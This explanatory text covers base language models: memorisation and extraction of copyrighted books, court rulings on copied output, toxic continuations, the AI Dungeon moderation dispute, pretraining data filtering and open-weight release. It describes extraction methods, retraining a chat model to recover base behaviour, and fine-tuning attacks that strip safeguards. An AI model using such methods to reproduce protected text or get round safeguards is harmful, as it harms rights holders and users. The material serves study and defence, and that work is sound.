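In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) separates the two versions for a similar reason. He calls models "vegan" if their developers use only licensed or out-of-copyright text, and thinks the base model qualifies but the chat version doesn't. He asked the chat version for an SVG, a type of computer image, of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that such an image "was generated in 1860" and described the bird's position on the saddle. The chat version had evidently not learned what an SVG is from Claude's feedback, but it could still have picked up a modern style.

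Luo and colleagues set stricter rules for TypewriterLM's training responses. Apart from a short list of function words, every word had to come from the historical passage behind the response. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge. In a comparison on 376 prompts, the better of the two resulting chat versions won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a historical model whose developer had let modern models write the training responses freely. TypewriterLM was still usable under the strict rules, but it lost slightly more often than it won, despite having more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900.

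Training on historical text can preserve details that modern models lose. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small Polish models trained on text from up to 1918. When a passage used the old spelling "-cya", the largest of these models switched to the modern "-cja" in 3% of the relevant words, while two modern base models did so in 45% and 77%. But a cutoff doesn't teach a model to tell decades apart. *Chronologic* (2026) found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade, and suggests that talkie's training data contains more text from the later years.

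*Chronologic* also found that every model it tested had at least some of a shared style that distinguishes language models from human writers. In talkie's chat version, some of that style could come from Claude. If the base version has it too, neither the web nor post-training can be the whole cause, and the method of training or sampling may be part of it. *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) proposes using historical models to study people living today. That work would have the same problem, because a difference between talkie and a modern person may be due to the century or to talkie being a language model.

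## Copied text, harmful output and safeguards

A base model writes whatever its training text makes likely, which is sometimes a word-for-word passage from that text. It can also produce insults and pornography learned from the same text, even in a story that began innocently. Developers mostly rely on chat training to deal with such output, so people who use base models need other safeguards.

### How likely a copied passage is

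Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. To measure it, researchers take a passage $z$, give the model the first $a$ tokens and calculate the probability that the next $j$ tokens match the original:

$$p=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}P(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

This is the usual formula for the probability of a text, applied to an existing text. One run of the network over the passage gives every factor, so researchers don't need to generate thousands of continuations and look for a match. The chance of at least one exact copy in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of an exact copy in one attempt.

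| Probability of each token | All 50 tokens, one attempt | At least one copy in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 99.97% |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | 0.14% |

A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.95 is almost certain to produce the passage within 100 attempts. At 0.8 per token, a user would need about 70,000 attempts on average. Probabilities are much lower for ordinary prose, where GPT-2 gave the real next token of human web text a typical probability of about one in 12. At that rate, it would match 50 tokens by luck about once in $10^{54}$ attempts.

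Sampling settings change the odds that a model copies a passage. Suppose each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.8 and one other token has the remaining 0.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the 0.8 to 0.88, and the chance of producing the whole passage rises from 0.0014% to 0.16%, more than a hundredfold. A writer who lowers the temperature to get cleaner prose also makes copying more likely.

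### Books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books could be extracted from 14 models. Every ten characters through each book, they took 100 tokens, used the first 50 as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of 87% per token. The tests used plain continuation, so they are directly relevant to how people use base models.

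The table shows what share of two novels lies in passages above three higher thresholds. Developers trained all three models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that included both novels.

| Model | Book | Probability 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
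| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

An average over the whole collection would hide how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues show distributions for two Llama models, and in both, most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text in extractable passages.

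The prompt for each 50-token passage comes from the real text, so a high score on these passages doesn't prove that a model can write out a whole book. To test this, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output, using a decoding method that looks for the most likely text. It produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The only help it got was at the ends of chapters, where it tended to end the document, so the program inserted the next chapter heading.

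Control tests show that chance is a very poor explanation for the copied text. Cooper and colleagues ran the same measurements on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only extractable text was the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The probability of extracting any other passage was below a ten-trillionth of one percent.

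It is harder to say why models memorise one book and not another. They memorise more of popular books, probably because fans quote them all over the web. But popularity can't explain why passages covering 49.1% of *The Alchemist* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers' choices also matter, such as whether they remove duplicate pages from the training text, although the companies may also have trained on different books.

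Prompt length also has a large effect. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of the novel in the prompt, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A low score with a short prompt therefore doesn't mean a book is safe from copying. The study also counted only exact matches and would miss a passage with one changed word, so its figures are lower bounds. Half of the 200 books were a random sample. Cooper and colleagues chose the others, many because they were popular or involved in a lawsuit, so the share of highly memorised books in the study is a poor guide to the share in Books3 as a whole.

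Chat training doesn't necessarily erase memorised text. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, without its base version. According to VentureBeat (2025), the researcher Jack Morris retrained it within two weeks to write plain text more like a base model, and in short tests the retrained model reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. Six excerpts are too few to estimate how much the model has memorised, and the outcome depends on whether he picked famous passages. Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution only "with some error". But the passages must have survived OpenAI's post-training, unless the new training text contained them.

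### Courts on memorised text

The regional court in Munich, Germany, has gone furthest in treating memorised text as a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics by nine German authors largely word for word in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025, granting its claims for an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed a further claim about altered lyrics that the chatbot had attributed to the real authors.

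In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, Meese (2025) explains that the court found two acts of copying, one in the model and one in the output. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, and the court accepted this defence for preparing the training data but not for the training itself. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, it made no difference that the model stored the lyrics as probability values.

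OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) gives its main argument, that models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies of their training data that someone could call up. This fits most of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested reasonably well, but it fits *Harry Potter* poorly, because Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the book when given its first words.

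The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail and still counts as a copy. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* says that, under the ruling, a stored work is an unlawful copy if a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. That test would probably cover a book that a model recites when given the first few words. It is less clear whether the test would cover a book that a model reproduces only in pieces, each prompted by a long quotation from the book. Suno has said it will appeal.

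The High Court in London reached a different result in November 2025, in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over an image generator. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Adde (2026) reports that on the evidence the model's weights never contained or stored infringing copies. This ruling conflicts less with the Munich one than it appears to, because Getty never claimed that the weights stored its photographs, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out. Getty argued that the weights were themselves an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have been an infringement, and it now has permission to appeal on this point. No English court has yet had to rule on a model that can reproduce the text of a novel.

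American courts have dealt mainly with training, and The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes the law as unsettled in November 2026. In June 2025 one judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, but he didn't excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, in a settlement that doesn't cover what its models write. Two days after the first ruling, another judge ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he added that unlicensed copying for training will often be illegal.

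In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court noted that the tool can't generate text, so the decision may not apply to language models. In the pending *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the US government has filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* says such briefs are only advisory.

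The European Union's highest court could narrow the differences within Europe. Its first case on chatbots, brought by the publisher Like Company against Google, is mostly about live press articles rather than memorised ones. In November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the court's adviser concluded that a chatbot that reuses such articles may infringe publishers' rights. Memorisation also came up at the hearing. Hong reports in Courthouse News that Google's lawyer accepted that a statistical system can't completely rule out reproducing existing text, but saw no evidence that it had happened in this case. The court has not yet ruled.

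### Publishing a continuation

The Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the copied lyrics, but the ruling offers little reassurance to a writer who runs a downloaded base model. OpenAI ran the chatbot in that case, and simple requests were enough to get the lyrics. Such a writer chooses the prompt and the settings, generates the text and then publishes it, which is a separate act. The law firm Härting warns that rights holders can bring claims against businesses that use AI as well as against its developers.

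Cooper and colleagues would divide responsibility for copied text according to how much effort the user made to get it. They see a stronger case against the developer if a simple prompt produces a copied passage, but think the user should bear some of the responsibility if it took hundreds or thousands of prompts. A novelist working in Loom fits neither case, because she may read hundreds of continuations without wanting a copy of anything.

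Choosing among branches still increases her risk. If she reads eight branches at each of 20 steps, the model has 160 chances to reproduce memorised text, compared with 20 if she read one branch per step. She is also more likely to keep a memorised paragraph because it may be the best written of the eight, since a professional wrote it and an editor corrected it.

Whether a base model copies an existing book depends mostly on the prompt. If the prompt contains a book's real title, its author's name and its first line, the most likely continuation is the book itself. An invented title in the same genre doesn't have this effect. To check for copying, a writer can search the web for distinctive phrases from the output, as *I Am Code*'s editors did with an imitation of Larkin. She can also compare continuations of the same prompt. If several of them share a long sentence at a temperature of 1,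 the model may be reciting.

A program that displays token probabilities offers a similar check. Fifty tokens with a typical probability above 87% would pass the threshold that Cooper and colleagues used. Loops and stock phrases can pass it too, so a high score is a reason to search for a source but doesn't prove that one exists. None of these checks will find a borrowed plot or a close paraphrase.

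### Toxic and sexual text after an innocent prompt

A hateful or sexual document can have a neutral opening. "My new neighbours moved in last week and" might begin a letter to a friend, a racist forum post or an erotic story. A program that samples many continuations will eventually produce a racist or erotic one, and once a continuation contains one slur, another becomes more likely.

RealToxicityPrompts made testing for toxic continuations standard in 2020, using about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. It sampled 25 short continuations of each opening and scored them with an automatic classifier. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings. That implies an average rate of 2.6% per continuation if those openings are equally risky, and a higher average if some are riskier than others. At 2.6%, a writer who reads 160 branches would see about four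 toxic ones.

The classifier gave higher toxicity scores to text containing swear words or certain mentions of minorities, and it could not distinguish a villain's insult from the author's opinion. A harmless crime novel could therefore get a high score.

More capable base models still wrote toxic text. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it tested the base and chat versions on ToxiGen, a set of sentences about minority groups. The base models wrote toxic continuations for 21% to 26% of the prompts, and the largest did no better than the smallest. The chat models' rates were close to zero. Some ToxiGen prompts are hateful themselves, so these figures can't be compared with GPT-2's, and they overstate the risk for someone who starts with a harmless scene.

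Base and chat models differ far more here than in any of the poetry or survey tests. Chat training clearly works for this purpose, though it may also discourage conflict in fiction.

### The AI Dungeon dispute

Moderating an open-ended story is much harder than scoring single sentences, as Latitude, the company behind the game AI Dungeon, found out in 2021. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 ran the stronger version of the game, noticed that some players were getting it to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to stop this, and Latitude introduced a filter in April.

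Players were angry about how Latitude moderated the scenes, though hardly anyone defended the scenes themselves. The filter reacted to harmless text. In a well-known example, mentioning an eight-year-old laptop triggered a warning. Players also complained that the game itself sometimes turned innocent stories sexual, so the filter might flag players for text the model had written. Latitude also said its staff might read flagged stories, including private ones. Many players cancelled their subscriptions.

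Such filters annoy many innocent people because most passages are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false warnings. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 passages break the rules, and a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 bad passages and 495 harmless ones, so 84% of its warnings are wrong. Correcting these mistakes requires staff to read the flagged passages, most of which are harmless private writing.

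Latitude later moved away from human review of private stories and tried to prevent the model from writing the forbidden scenes. By then some players had left for NovelAI, a rival service that launched in 2021 with openly available models and encrypted stories. OpenAI could set rules for Latitude because Latitude depended on its servers, but it could not do the same for a company that ran someone else's open weights.

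### Filtering the training text

Base models pick up some refusals from their training text, but they aren't specifically trained to refuse, so they are easier to misuse deliberately than chat models. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data is one safeguard that doesn't require chat training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. A program first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining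 collection. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Because always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the full set, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter format, where the model judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

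Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its safeguards need to survive that training. Earlier methods, which add safeguards after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps of training designed to undo them. The filtered models resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They also still lacked the harmful knowledge after ordinary training on encyclopedia articles, which was enough to undo the strongest rival method.

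O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't a lot, since someone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, because the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators over $200,000. Their models were also small and weak by current standards, and a stronger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

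Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. When the prompt included a relevant abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Combining the filter with a safeguard added after pretraining helped, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that such attacks may add little danger when a person could look up the same information directly.

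On toxicity, O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

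This explanation fits the results so far, but it is a hypothesis formed after seeing them. The experiment by Tice and colleagues complicates it, because filtering out most text about AI did change a tendency. A direct test would filter both a body of facts and a kind of behaviour out of one corpus, then try to restore each with equal effort in a model trained on it.

Filters make base models less useful to writers in ways that standard tests don't measure. A list of keywords can't distinguish a laboratory manual from a novel about an epidemic, so the strict filter may have removed both. A filter for sex and violence would remove much of the crime and horror fiction from which a base model learns the style of those genres.

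### Output filters, restricted access and licences

A company that hosts a base model can check prompts and continuations with a separate classifier. This leaves the model's range intact and lets the company update the filter without retraining anything. The company could also compare each continuation with an index of copyrighted books and withhold long matches, which would catch exact copies but not paraphrases.

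An output filter works only on the host's servers, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. On a server, the filter still has the weakness that AI Dungeon's players discovered. A passage that would be alarming in a manual may be harmless in a thriller, and a classifier that processes one passage at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

Restricted access lets a developer vet researchers before they use a base model. OpenAI keeps the base version of GPT-4 private, so it can monitor how researchers use the model and withdraw access if something goes wrong. But the company also decides which questions outsiders may study, and researchers without access cannot repeat the experiments of those who have it.

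Licences are the weakest of these safeguards. Meta's use policy for Llama gives the company grounds to object to misuse, but Meta can't see what people do with the model on their own computers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b under the same permissive licence as TrueBase, so Morris could publish his altered version without asking permission.

### For and against open release

Much of what outsiders know about base models depends on open weights. Cooper and colleagues needed the probability of every token in a book, which chat services rarely provide. Comparing base and chat models on randomness, survey answers and refusals required both sets of weights. Open release also helps people with no interest in research. It let AI Dungeon's players move to a service with other rules, and lets an artist keep using a model its developer would have withdrawn.

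The main objection is that release is irreversible. A company can correct a model it hosts, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Hugging Face recorded about 105,000 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025, almost a year after its release. If someone discovers that such a model has a dangerous ability or has memorized a whole novel, every existing copy will still have the problem. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the strongest open models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so even if earlier releases caused no harm, that is limited evidence that the next one will be harmless.

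If copyright law treats a model as a copy of each book it has memorised, every download may distribute those books again. Cooper and colleagues point out that American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work and that a court could order a developer to destroy the model. They see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, which may have memorised just as much. But they don't favour blanket protection either, because a developer who deliberately trained on many copies of a book would have knowingly increased the risk.

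The extra risk of releasing a base model depends on what else the developer publishes. If the chat version's weights are already open, withholding the base version offers little protection against a determined person, as gpt-oss-20b shows. It mainly protects people who would otherwise get abusive text by accident, and a clear warning might protect them almost as well. If the developer publishes no other weights, releasing the base model adds much more risk, because the developer also loses the monitoring and filtering that a hosted service allows.

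West and Potts, whose experiments make one of the best cases for base models, don't argue for releasing them to the public. They write in their ethics statement that they "only advocate for the deployment of safe systems to the general public", and that their results don't imply that developers should make large, untested base models widely available. They claim that current chat training may destroy useful abilities, which a developer could address by changing the training instead of releasing the base model.

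A developer who wants to release a base model can also reduce the potential for misuse by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Removing duplicate books would lower the risk of copying. talkie goes further than either measure, since its old corpus contains little modern science and almost any book it reproduces is out of copyright in the United States. However, a cutoff date does not remove the prejudices of the period, and talkie has learned from those too.
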